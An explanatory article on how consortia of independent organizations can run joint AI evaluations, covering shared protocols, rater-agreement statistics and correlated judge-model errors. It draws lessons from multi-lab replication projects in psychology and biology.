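# Running AI evaluations through consortia of independent organizations

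## What a joint evaluation is and how agreement between evaluators is measured

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The evaluator typically gives the system a set of items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, scores each answer, and reports a summary such as the pass rate. In a joint evaluation, several organizations test one or more AI systems under an agreed plan. The organizations that draw up the plan and share responsibility for it form a consortium. Each participating organization or laboratory is called a site.

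Government institutes, companies and outside auditors have all begun to test AI jointly, later than some other fields adopted similar methods. Psychologists have for years repeated single experiments in many laboratories at once, and newsrooms have formed networks to review each other's fact-checks. People in each field hope that a joint verdict deserves more trust than one organization's verdict. Sometimes it does, but organizations that all make the same mistake will also agree, so readers need a way to tell how much independent evidence supports an agreed result.

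### Who runs evaluations

Definitions of an evaluation differ in breadth. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on general-purpose AI, uses the word for any empirical assessment of a system's components, capabilities, behaviour or impact. This includes red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, uses it for a set of tasks that an evaluator presents to a model. The arithmetic below concerns this narrower kind of test.

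Developers usually test their own systems first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage internal process in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). One team assesses what the model can do, then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may join at either stage to confirm a claim, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. At a 2024 workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence argued against relying on the internal process alone, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

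A third-party evaluator is an organization that tests an AI system it neither built nor sells. Some are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), while its US counterpart has far less. Others are specialized private auditors, a younger field whose members are all in the United States or the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and lets the EU's AI Office run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so, as Paskov and colleagues note.

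An evaluator outside a company can still depend on it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may take payment from the developers they assess, or sell them other services. A group of third-party evaluators has responded with minimum operating conditions that cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when to step aside. Access is the harder problem, because developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts. After Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still described independent evaluation as dependent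 on the goodwill of a few companies.

### Why organizations test together

Organizations evaluate jointly partly because few of them employ virologists, security engineers and fluent speakers of a dozen languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the government network agree that evaluations should consider several languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. A consortium can assign each language to a site whose staff speak it.

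A joint study also makes the result less dependent on any single organization's money, staff or relations with the developer. This benefit is smaller when all the sites get their access from the same company on the same terms, because they all depend on that company.

Joint evaluations can also expose errors. An organization working alone may never notice a fault in its own scoring code or in how a provider serves the model. Different providers can run the same model with different context lengths or reduced numerical precision, which can materially change its capabilities. If a second organization follows the same instructions and gets a different score, the difference is worth investigating. This happened in the first joint test by government institutes, where scores for one model differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

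Such a check works only if one organization can run another's test. Paskov and colleagues call this portability and distinguish it from reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Software that works with any model helps with both, but a consortium also needs written rules.

### The working rules of a joint evaluation

The shared protocol is the written procedure that every site agrees to follow. It fixes the items, the wording and format of prompts, the model's settings and the way sites turn answers into scores. Under the Network's guidance, scoring should always be the same across the models being compared, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. The prompts and settings need not always be the same, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can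 do need elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and other effort that bring out its best performance.

In a consortium this creates a conflict. Strict prompts make results comparable across sites but may understate what the model can do. Letting sites improve the prompts favors skilled sites and so adds between-site variation, meaning differences in results that come from who ran the test rather than from chance in the sample. As a partial remedy, the guidance suggests keeping the items used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. Its suggested starting point is two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80% of the set for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported result. This requires a larger test, since a consortium that wants 156 items in its final score would need roughly 520 to 780 in all.

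Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses, exclusions and analyses that researchers make before they see the data. It stops them from later choosing the analysis that gives the answer they like best. The Network's guidance also recommends preregistration, but uses the term for a requirement that evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model. The guidance does not mention publication, so a consortium could meet that standard entirely in private, and outsiders could not check what it had planned.

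Many answers can't be checked against an answer key, so they need raters, people who assign a label or score to each item. A rater might decide, for example, whether a chatbot's reply gives dangerous advice. Before the main work, raters go through calibration, in which they score the same items, compare their answers and refine the scoring guide until they all apply it the same way. Remaining disagreements go to adjudication, where they are settled by an agreed method such as discussion, a majority vote or a senior rater's decision. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that human raters agreed on 49 of 50 items in one validation set and that the other item went to adjudication. The figure to report is 49 of 50, the agreement before adjudication, because adjudication resolves every disagreement and the agreement afterwards doesn't show how well the raters understood the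 guide.

The choice of adjudication rule can change results substantially. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that matched at least one expert on 83% of judgments but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. A consortium that picks its reference standard after seeing both figures can make the grader look much better or worse.

The grader in that case was a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's output. Judge models are cheap and fast, and joint evaluations with thousands of answers rely on them. The Network advises evaluators to validate a judge model against human ratings on a representative sample, and to keep logs of its decisions along with those of the model under test.

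### When more sites help

An evaluation score is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary from sample to sample. For pass/fail items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. With 156 items and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

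Suppose that eight sites each test the same model on 156 items, and that differences between the sites, such as in prompts, settings and scoring habits, shift their scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single site's score then has two sources of error, the limited number of items and the differences between sites. Each contributes a variance of 4² = 16, so the standard error is √(16 + 16) = 5.7 points.

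If every site draws its own items, averaging across the eight sites reduces the error from both site differences and item selection, and the standard error of the mean is √((16 + 16)/8) = 2.0 points. If all eight use the same 156 items, a selection that happens to be unusually hard lowers every site's score. Averaging then reduces only the error from site differences, and the standard error is √(16/8 + 16) = 4.2 points.

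| Design | Standard error of the result | Worth how many independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5.7 points | 1 |
| Eight sites, each with its own items | 2.0 points | 8 |
| Eight sites, all with the same items | 4.2 points | 1.8 |

The last column comes from a formula that survey statisticians have long used. If the errors of k sources have an average correlation r, the sources are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. When the sites use the same items, half of each site's error variance is shared (16 out of 32), so r = 0.5 and the eight sites are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. The result can't exceed 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even a hundred sites would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

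This calculation assumes that all the sampling error comes from the choice of items. In practice some of it comes from the model, which may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, and that part does average out across sites. The size of the effect depends on the test. In Miller's textbook case, where item difficulty spreads evenly from impossible to certain, the items account for only a third of the variance, so the eight sites would have a standard error of 2.9 points and be worth 3.7 independent sites. On real tests, the items' share can be larger. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated runs of the same item on a programming benchmark and found values between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. Those values put the eight-site standard error between 3.5 and 4.2 points.

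A consortium would use the same items at every site mainly to make comparisons. When scores for two sites or two models come from different questions, a gap between them may be due to the questions. On common items, an analyst can take the difference item by item, which cancels the shared difficulty. If the two models' item scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference compared with using separate items. The choice of items also depends on the purpose of the score. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider pool of items the benchmark represents. If a consortium cares only about those 156 questions, there is no error from the choice of items, and the standard error falls to √(16/8) = 1.4 points. A common core of items plus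 a separate set for each site would serve both purposes but take more organizing.

Multilingual tests need particular care because a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages each. When Miller accounted for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Ten sites that each translate the same questions therefore learn more about a model's performance across languages than about its mathematical ability.

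Adding sites does not remove a bias that all of them share. Suppose every site uses the same judge model, which wrongly rejects enough good answers to lower each pass rate by 5 points. Eight sites with separate items would report about 45% for a model whose true rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 49%. Thirty-two sites would narrow the interval to between 43 and 47%, making the consortium more confident in a wrong figure.

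### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

A consortium has raters score the same items to see whether they apply a scoring guide the same way. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate how consistently raters apply the guide, because two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree even if they pay no attention.

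Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and it is negative when agreement is below chance.

Take two sets of 100 answers, each scored by raters A and B:

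| | Balanced set | Set with few failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 40 | 85 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 5 |
| Only A passes it | 10 | 5 |
| Only B passes it | 10 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each rater passes half the answers. By chance, they would both pass 25% of the answers and both fail 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the set with few failures, each rater passes 90%. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is lower than in the balanced set even though the raters agree more often.

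Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract reasoning from court decisions, one rating had a kappa of −0.11 even though 78.6% of the paired scores matched exactly and none differed by more than one point. Some researchers therefore drop kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* replaces it with measures that depend less on how common each label is. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement for two labels at one half regardless of how often raters use each label, and would give 0.80 for the set with few failures.

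That goes too far if the rare label is the one that matters. Of the 15 answers in that set that at least one rater failed, both raters failed only five. In a safety test the failures are the dangerous replies, so agreeing on only a third of them is a serious problem, which the 90% agreement figure hides and kappa only partly shows. It seems wiser to report several statistics along with the raw counts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for judge models.

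Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones, so it suits a consortium whose raters each see only part of the material. With two raters and no missing ratings, alpha stays close to kappa, at 0.60 and 0.45 for the two sets above.

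A low alpha alone is not enough to tell why graders disagree. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows this with simulated grades in which human graders consistently scored higher than judge models. Alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after the researchers subtracted each grader's estimated leniency. The graders had differed mostly in strictness, which a consortium can correct, and much less in which answers they thought better.

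### Agreement without accuracy

High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judge models from seven model families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges. The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

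The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for sites also applies to judges, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better, on all three datasets of this kind. Other studies have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judge models are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that 32 are equivalent to about two.

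Using a variety of judge models reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A consortium therefore gains more from adding a judge built by another developer than from giving the same judge a new prompt. But 0.34 is still a high correlation, and the 21 judges provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Sites that grade separately with popular judge models may be much less independent than they look, and human ratings remain the obvious way to check.

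### Separating sites, items and chance

Kappa, alpha and the effective number of sites each summarize the data in one number, whereas a hierarchical model separates the sources of variation. It treats each score as the sum of an overall level, a site effect, an item effect and a remainder, and estimates how much the site and item effects vary. If one site scores higher than the rest on nearly all items, the model attributes the gap to the site. If AI models fail an item at every site, the item is hard. If a site differs from the others on only a few items, the site and those items interact, perhaps because its raters read one rule differently. Differences between repeated runs of the same item at the same site are due to chance. The model also pulls the estimate for a site with little data towards the average of the others (partial pooling), so that an odd result from a small site is not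 mistaken for a real difference. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software that fits such models to AI evaluations.

Distinguishing an interaction from chance requires more than one run per item, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same set of calls, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the calls. The rest came from the choice of model and from how particular models scored particular calls.

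The number of sites limits how precisely a consortium can estimate the variation between them. Eight sites supply only eight observations of how sites differ, even if each runs thousands of items. Even if the consortium could observe the site effects directly, an estimated standard deviation of 4 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.6 to 8.1.

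## Many Labs and the Psychological Science Accelerator: one protocol in many laboratories

By the early 2010s, many psychologists suspected that a good share of their field's published findings would not hold up if someone repeated the experiment. A single failed repetition settled little, because the participants might have differed, either team might have made an error, or either result might have been a fluke. The Many Labs projects, which Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science helped to lead, ran the same experiments in dozens of laboratories at once to see how much a result depended on which laboratory ran the experiment.

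### One procedure on every screen

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported the first project in *Investigating variation in replicability*. They retested 13 effects (differences or relationships reported in earlier studies) in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They chose short studies that could run in a web browser and mostly compared just two conditions. A single online system delivered the same procedure to every participant and stored all the answers in one database, with a code for each site. To join, a laboratory had to follow local ethics rules and the protocol, test at least 80 people, post a video of a simulated session, and document its recruitment and any changes it made.

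The second, much larger project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), retested 28 effects in 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. The team divided the effects into two half-hour sessions, and each sample completed one, so each effect was tested in about half the samples. Some sites fell well short of the 80 participants they had agreed to test, and the smallest sample had 16.

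Researchers nominated more than 100 effects for this second project, and the team narrowed them to 32. It looked for short, widely cited studies on varied topics, including some effects that it expected to differ between populations. The team then asked the original authors for materials and for any conditions under which the effect might not appear. After hearing back, it replaced some studies and dropped one because its authors strongly objected. It cut three more because pilot sessions ran too long. The team never claimed that the remaining 28 were representative, and they are easy to standardize. Many other experiments depend more on the experimenter's skill. In laboratory biology, for instance, sites in a Brazilian replication project departed from their protocols.

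The project also tested some of the original researchers' warnings. One study had found that Americans expect a rich person to live in the north of a fictional city. The researchers pointed out that north is also up on an upright monitor, and that people associate up with good things. Ten sites therefore had some participants use tablets lying flat on a table. Among participants whose home town had its wealth in the north, the effect was almost the same on the flat tablets (Cohen's d = 1.03) as in the project as a whole (0.99). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

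All sites used the same procedure, but some adapted the wording to their language and country. Sites working in other languages translated the materials, then had them translated back into English to check that the meaning had survived. They converted a fictional manager's salary to local currency and changed an essay about capital punishment to fit the country's law. The first project had been less thorough, back-translating only three of its six translations from English. It also showed participants in every country an American flag in an experiment on whether seeing the national flag makes people more conservative, so only the US samples counted as a direct test.

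Before any site in the second project collected data, a journal reviewed the materials and protocols, and the team preregistered the accepted design on a public website. No site could see the outcomes until data collection had ended. The analysts later changed their plans for seven of the 28 effects, mostly in technical ways such as using a different significance test. They explained why and compared the results under the old and new plans, so readers can judge whether the changes mattered.

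### What replicated, and how much the sites differed

In the first project, 10 of the 13 effects replicated and two did not. The remaining effect was that people become more willing to meet members of another group after imagining such a meeting. It was statistically significant in the expected direction in only four of the 36 samples, and in the wrong direction in one, but the pooled effect was slightly above zero. Klein and colleagues list it separately as weak support in their abstract but count it as a success in their discussion, for a total of 11. A consortium that wants one headline number should decide in advance how to count such a case.

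In Many Labs 2, 15 of the 28 effects were significant in the original direction at the usual threshold of p < .05, and 14 at a much stricter one. Most effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 to 0.15.

Pooling revealed effects that most sites would have missed. One experiment used the trolley dilemma, a moral puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. The pooled effect size (d) was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.30, but about 82% of the individual samples showed no significant effect. With 100 participants split evenly between two conditions, the standard error of d is about 0.2, so a laboratory of typical size would probably have reported that a real effect failed to replicate.

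Many Labs 2 calculated its pooled figures by combining all participants and ignoring which site had tested them. This leaves out the uncertainty from differences between sites. The omission does little harm with about 60 samples per effect, because the site differences largely average out. They would not do so with only eight sites, so a small consortium should include the sites in its statistical model.

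The projects are best known for finding that results depended little on the site. In Many Labs 2, about 78% of the variation in results was associated with the effect under study and 0.4% with the sample. In the first project, the figures were 75% and 0.5%. These percentages are easy to overread because the effects ranged from zero to a d of about 1.8, and differences between sites would look small beside such a range. The figure for samples also reflects only whether a site tends to get larger results across all effects, so a larger result on one effect and a smaller one on another would largely cancel out.

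Both teams therefore also examined each effect separately. In Many Labs 2, results varied between samples more than chance would explain for 11 of the 28 effects, most of which were among the largest effects. The estimated standard deviation of the true effect across samples, called tau, exceeded 0.20 for one effect and was around 0.10 for eight others, which the team considered slight variation. Results depended little on whether people took part in a laboratory or online, or on the order of the tasks.

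These averages can still hide a real difference. In the fictional-city experiment, US participants placed the rich person further north than the poor one (d = 1.03), while Hong Kong participants placed the rich person further south (d = −0.55). The original researchers had predicted this because wealth in Hong Kong is concentrated in the south. The pooled d of 0.40 describes neither group. A consortium that tests an AI system in many languages could hide similar differences by publishing only an average.

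### Testing whether expert review helps

When a replication fails, the original authors often blame the protocol. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which published 100 replications in 2015, the original authors had raised concerns in advance about 11 that the replicators did not fully resolve. Only one of the 11 succeeded, and critics cited the unresolved concerns as a likely reason. Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested that explanation directly. (Many Labs 4, whose preregistration later came into dispute, had looked at the original authors' involvement for a single effect.)

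They took ten of the 11 studies and ran each with two protocols. One followed the 2015 replication. The other incorporated the original authors' criticisms and then went through peer review at a journal. The journal's editor invited the original authors to review it, or other experts if they were unavailable or unwilling. Some revisions were small, such as using pictures of frogs instead of caterpillars in a study of children. Others replaced the whole scenario. In a study of victims and perpetrators, a story about an employee who takes leave for a honeymoon became one about a student whose roommate wants them to move out. In all, 59 sites tested 13,955 people. For half of the studies, the sites randomly assigned participants to a protocol. This was not possible in the other studies, for instance because one protocol recruited people online and the other brought students into a laboratory.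 In those studies, a difference in results between the protocols could also come from differences between the participants.

Expert review made almost no difference to the effect sizes. Measured as correlations (r, from −1 to 1), the effects were on average 0.002 larger with the revised protocols, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. In a second analysis, the difference was 0.014. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Two of the ten effects were significant with the revised protocol, and none were with the old one. However, the two protocols differed significantly for only one of those two effects, and one such difference in ten comparisons could easily happen by chance.

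The study could have detected a much smaller benefit than the critics' explanation implied. The 2015 replications of these studies produced effects about 0.27 smaller than the originals, and Ebersole and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 to 0.075 between protocols, depending on how much results varied. If poor design had caused most of the drop, better protocols should have reversed much of it. But the result is weaker evidence about expert review in general, because most of these effects were probably close to zero and no protocol can reveal an effect that is barely there.

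Other researchers predicted the outcome poorly. In a prediction market with 31 traders, prices implied that about three of the ten effects would replicate with either protocol, but prices were almost uncorrelated with which effects replicated (r = 0.07). This suggests that experts may find it hard to predict which protocol changes will matter, which is a reason to test disputed changes when a consortium has the resources.

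The project's two organizers also drafted the summary report and sent it for peer review when Nosek knew none of the results and Ebersole knew only those of the two studies he had helped to run. This made it harder to fit the wording and analysis to the results. An AI consortium could do the same with little extra work by writing its report with blanks for the scores.

### A standing network of laboratories

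Each Many Labs project had to recruit its sites again. In 2017 the psychologist Christopher Chartier called for a permanent network, which became the Psychological Science Accelerator. By July 2018 it had 346 laboratories in 53 countries (Moshontz, Campbell and colleagues, 2018, *The Psychological Science Accelerator*). An undated talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide lists more than 1,400 individual members from over 70 countries.

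The founding paper describes how the network chooses its studies. Researchers inside or outside the network submit a proposal with hypotheses, materials, an analysis plan and, if possible, analysis code tested on simulated data. A selection committee considers the proposal without the authors' names and votes on whether the network could carry it out. Ten people then review it, including two experts from outside the network, while the director asks member laboratories whether they are willing to collect data. The committee makes the final choice by vote. Network members who have submitted a proposal and their close colleagues do not evaluate any proposals from that round.

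A logistics committee then matches laboratories to the study based on how many participants it needs, each laboratory's capacity, software and equipment, and whether the sites together cover enough of the world. Laboratories agree to the timeline and authorship rules before they begin. After preregistration they rehearse the procedure and, where appropriate, record a demonstration with mock participants. A project management committee reviews the recordings and gives feedback before it allows data collection to start. The first Many Labs project also asked for a video, but laboratories did not need approval of it to start.

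Authority in the network is more concentrated than its principle of "decentralized authority" might suggest. Committees make the major decisions by majority vote, but at the time of the founding paper the director appointed their members, and the leadership team had not yet set up elections. The researchers who propose a study also carry out its main analysis and draft the paper. A network team can check the code and data afterwards, but Moshontz and colleagues do not describe this check as required. The lack of a required check would be a weakness in an AI evaluation, because whoever proposed a test may have an interest in showing that it works.

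The network's first large study shows how much the choice of analysis can matter even when data collection goes well. Jones and colleagues (2021) asked whether people in 11 world regions judge faces along the same two dimensions, roughly pleasantness and dominance, that researchers had found mainly in Western samples. With the original method of analysis, the two-dimensional model held up across the regions. With an alternative method that allowed the dimensions to be correlated, it held up much less well, and collecting data at more sites could not have settled which method was right.

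The rules on data release are worth copying. By default, the network makes all of a study's data public, releasing one part soon after collection and the rest several months later. Outside researchers can look for patterns in the first part before they can see the rest, then check whether those patterns also appear in the later release.

### Credit and the cost of coordination

Large teams need to credit people who did very different amounts of work. In Many Labs 2, every contributor who met the requirements for design and data collection became an author. The Accelerator lets each study's lead authors set the criteria in advance and uses a standard list of roles to record who did what. Its founding paper lists authors in tiers, with five who were central to the first draft and 65 others who contributed to reviewing and editing. Recording roles helps readers, who might otherwise assume that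 everyone on a long author list vouches for the result. Someone who tested 100 students in one city may know that session well but know nothing about the code that produced the final figures.

Moshontz and colleagues recognized this risk and warned that responsibility for tasks such as error-checking could become so diffuse that nobody acts. They hoped that small committees with specific duties would help. The problem remains common. Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Big Team Science*, asked 32 experienced managers of large collaborations to rate 75 possible problems from 1 to 4, first for how often they occur and then for how much harm they do. Several of the problems that stood out would also affect an AI consortium:

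| Problem | Most common rating for frequency | Most common rating for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | 4 | 4 |
| Collaborators' availability | 4 | 4 |
| Ethics approval | 4 | 3–4 |
| Diffuse responsibility | 3–4 | 4 |
| Lead team abandons the project | 2 | 4 |

The sample was small, and most contributors to the survey also co-wrote the paper. They had mostly led projects that finished, so the survey probably understates how often lead teams give up, as Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge.

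Ethics approval takes effort at every site because each institution has its own rules. The Accelerator provides template documents, but laboratories still have to adapt and submit them. The managers reported that difficulties with approval can make a laboratory withdraw. A larger team does not necessarily mean less work for each member, because the work of translation, compliance and scheduling grows with the number of sites.

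Much of this work depends on volunteers and on the resources laboratories already have, which limits what the network can study. In 2018 it selected only projects that needed no expensive or uncommon equipment. *The Challenges and Payoffs of In-Person Big-Team Science* describes a demanding in-person study that the network later ran with more than 2,500 Black undergraduates at over 20 US universities. The study concerned stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group.

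*The Benefits, Barriers, and Risks of Big-Team Science* (Forscher et al., 2023) argues that large teams are hard to sustain because universities and funders still assume that a senior scientist and a few trainees do the research. It recommends properly paid staff with clear roles. It also warns that a big-team organization could be taken over by unaccountable leaders, become too conservative, or "make mistakes at a grand scale". Using the same script at every site is what makes the method attractive, but it also means that an error in the script reaches every site.

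### What an AI consortium can copy

Much of the Many Labs procedure would work at least as well for AI evaluations. Sites can run identical code with identical prompts and settings, send their results to a central database, and not look at any scores until every site has finished. They can also check each other more closely than psychologists could, because a full log of an AI evaluation records every prompt and answer, while a video of a simulated session shows only what a laboratory intended to do.

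The small differences between Many Labs sites are a poor guide to how closely AI evaluators will agree. Central software gave nearly every participant the same procedure, which left the sites little room to differ. If each institute runs its own version of a test, its choices about prompts, tools and scoring can also make results differ. Each extra site also adds less evidence in AI evaluation, because evaluators usually all test the same model, often with the same items, whereas every psychology laboratory brought in new participants.

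Psychologists could also work slowly. The Many Labs 2 team invited sites to join in early 2014, and the journal accepted its paper in October 2018. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. It can also change the model, the filters around it or the default settings without changing the name, so two sites that test a month apart may be testing different systems. Differences caused by the test date would then appear in the analysis as variation between sites.

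An AI consortium should therefore ask for a fixed version of the model and have all sites test it in the same short window. Each site could also run the same small set of items at the start and end of that window. If the scores differ by more than they usually do between repeated runs, something has probably changed, and the consortium can investigate before it publishes. If the developer has released the model's weights, sites can keep their own copies, as long as they all run them the same way.

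Prompts raise a problem similar to translation. The same wording does not suit every model, just as an essay about capital punishment means something different in a country that has abolished it. Developers will probably object that a protocol fails to bring out what their model can do, much as the original researchers did in psychology. A fair response would be to follow the design of Many Labs 5, with each site running both the consortium's prompts and the developer's preferred ones on the same items and reporting both scores. The developer may well be right more often than the psychologists were, because better elicitation can reveal a real ability, while better protocols could do little for effects that were close to zero.

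Other parts of the psychologists' practice need to be stricter for AI evaluations. Many Labs 2 could drop an effect when the original authors objected, because it did not claim to cover a representative set of effects. A consortium that compares the leading AI systems would mislead readers if it let a developer withdraw after seeing the test, unless its report disclosed the withdrawal. Staged data release also needs to be stricter, because developers may train on test items once they are public, deliberately or not. A consortium that plans to reuse a test therefore has to keep some items private for as long as it uses them.

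A consortium can remedy diffuse responsibility by paying one site that did not write the scoring code to recalculate every published figure from the raw logs, and by naming the person who does the recalculation. This remedy costs less in AI than in psychology.

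## The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative: laboratories that departed from the protocol

Laboratory biology is harder to standardize than the Many Labs projects, in which nearly every participant saw the same screens, because each site has to grow its own cells or house its own animals. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, run from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, planned 180 runs, repeating 60 published experiments in three laboratories each. The 56 laboratories that contributed data departed from their registered protocols in 95% of the runs, and only half of the 180 planned runs produced a result that the project accepted as valid.

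In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (2019), Amaral, Neves and colleagues expected results in 2021. The team posted a first preprint in April 2025 and later a corrected version, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), which eLife published with its reviewers' comments. The organizers said in an eLife interview, *Reproducibility*, that the budget was about 1.2 million reais ($208,000). The money came from the Serrapilheira Institute, a philanthropic funder with no financial stake in the results. The institute hired two of the coordinators midway through the project.

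### Three protocols for each experiment

The team chose three common methods that many Brazilian laboratories could carry out. The MTT assay uses a dye to estimate how many cells in a dish are alive, and RT-PCR measures how active a gene is. The elevated plus maze tests anxiety in rodents by recording how long they stay on the exposed arms of a raised, cross-shaped platform.

The coordinators searched papers published from 1998 to 2017 and took from each the first statistically significant comparison that used one of these methods. They left out experiments that cost more than 5,000 reais (about $1,300) per run or needed materials not sold commercially. They offered the rest to the laboratories until 20 experiments for each method had three sites. This removed a large share of the candidates, including 67 of 89 PCR experiments, which the sites lacked the skills or equipment to do. *Two years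 into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* (Neves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020) calls the sample "quasi-random", which seems fair. The sample covers ordinary papers better than a selection of famous ones would, but it favors cheap and simple experiments.

For each experiment, the coordinators copied the method from the original paper into a draft and marked the missing details as gaps. Each laboratory filled the gaps on its own, without knowing the source paper or its findings, so the three sites worked from three different protocols. The coordinators also contacted the original authors but kept their answers out of the protocols, to learn how often a laboratory could repeat a finding from the published description alone. An AI consortium could use the same design to find out whether a published test is described well enough for others to run, but it would be a poor way to get comparable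 scores.

At least two people reviewed each protocol, usually a member of another laboratory and a coordinator, both of whom could see the original paper. The team preregistered the protocol after further rounds of questions and, for animal studies, ethics approval. The team set sample sizes to give each run a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

Incomplete methods sections are common outside Brazil too. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone. Unlike the Brazilian team, they relied on the original authors to fill the gaps. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the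 experiments, and were no help or never replied for 32%. Journal reviewers approved the protocols before laboratory work began, but 67% still needed changes once it was under way. The project completed 50 of its 193 experiments. The Brazilian sites completed a larger share, 143 of their 180 runs, probably because their experiments were simpler.

### Why laboratories broke their own protocols

Laboratories departed from the protocol in 88% of MTT runs, 98% of PCR runs and every maze run. The most common reason was that the cells or animals behaved differently than the laboratory expected. Limits of the building or equipment and trouble with suppliers and permits also caused many departures. Deliberate choices and mistakes by the laboratory accounted for a smaller share.

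These figures include every recorded departure, however small. On a scale from 1 (no relevant difference) to 5 (too different to count as a direct replication), laboratories rated their own departures 1.9 on average, while the committee that later reviewed the runs rated them 2.5. A consortium that relies on sites to grade their own compliance should expect some leniency.

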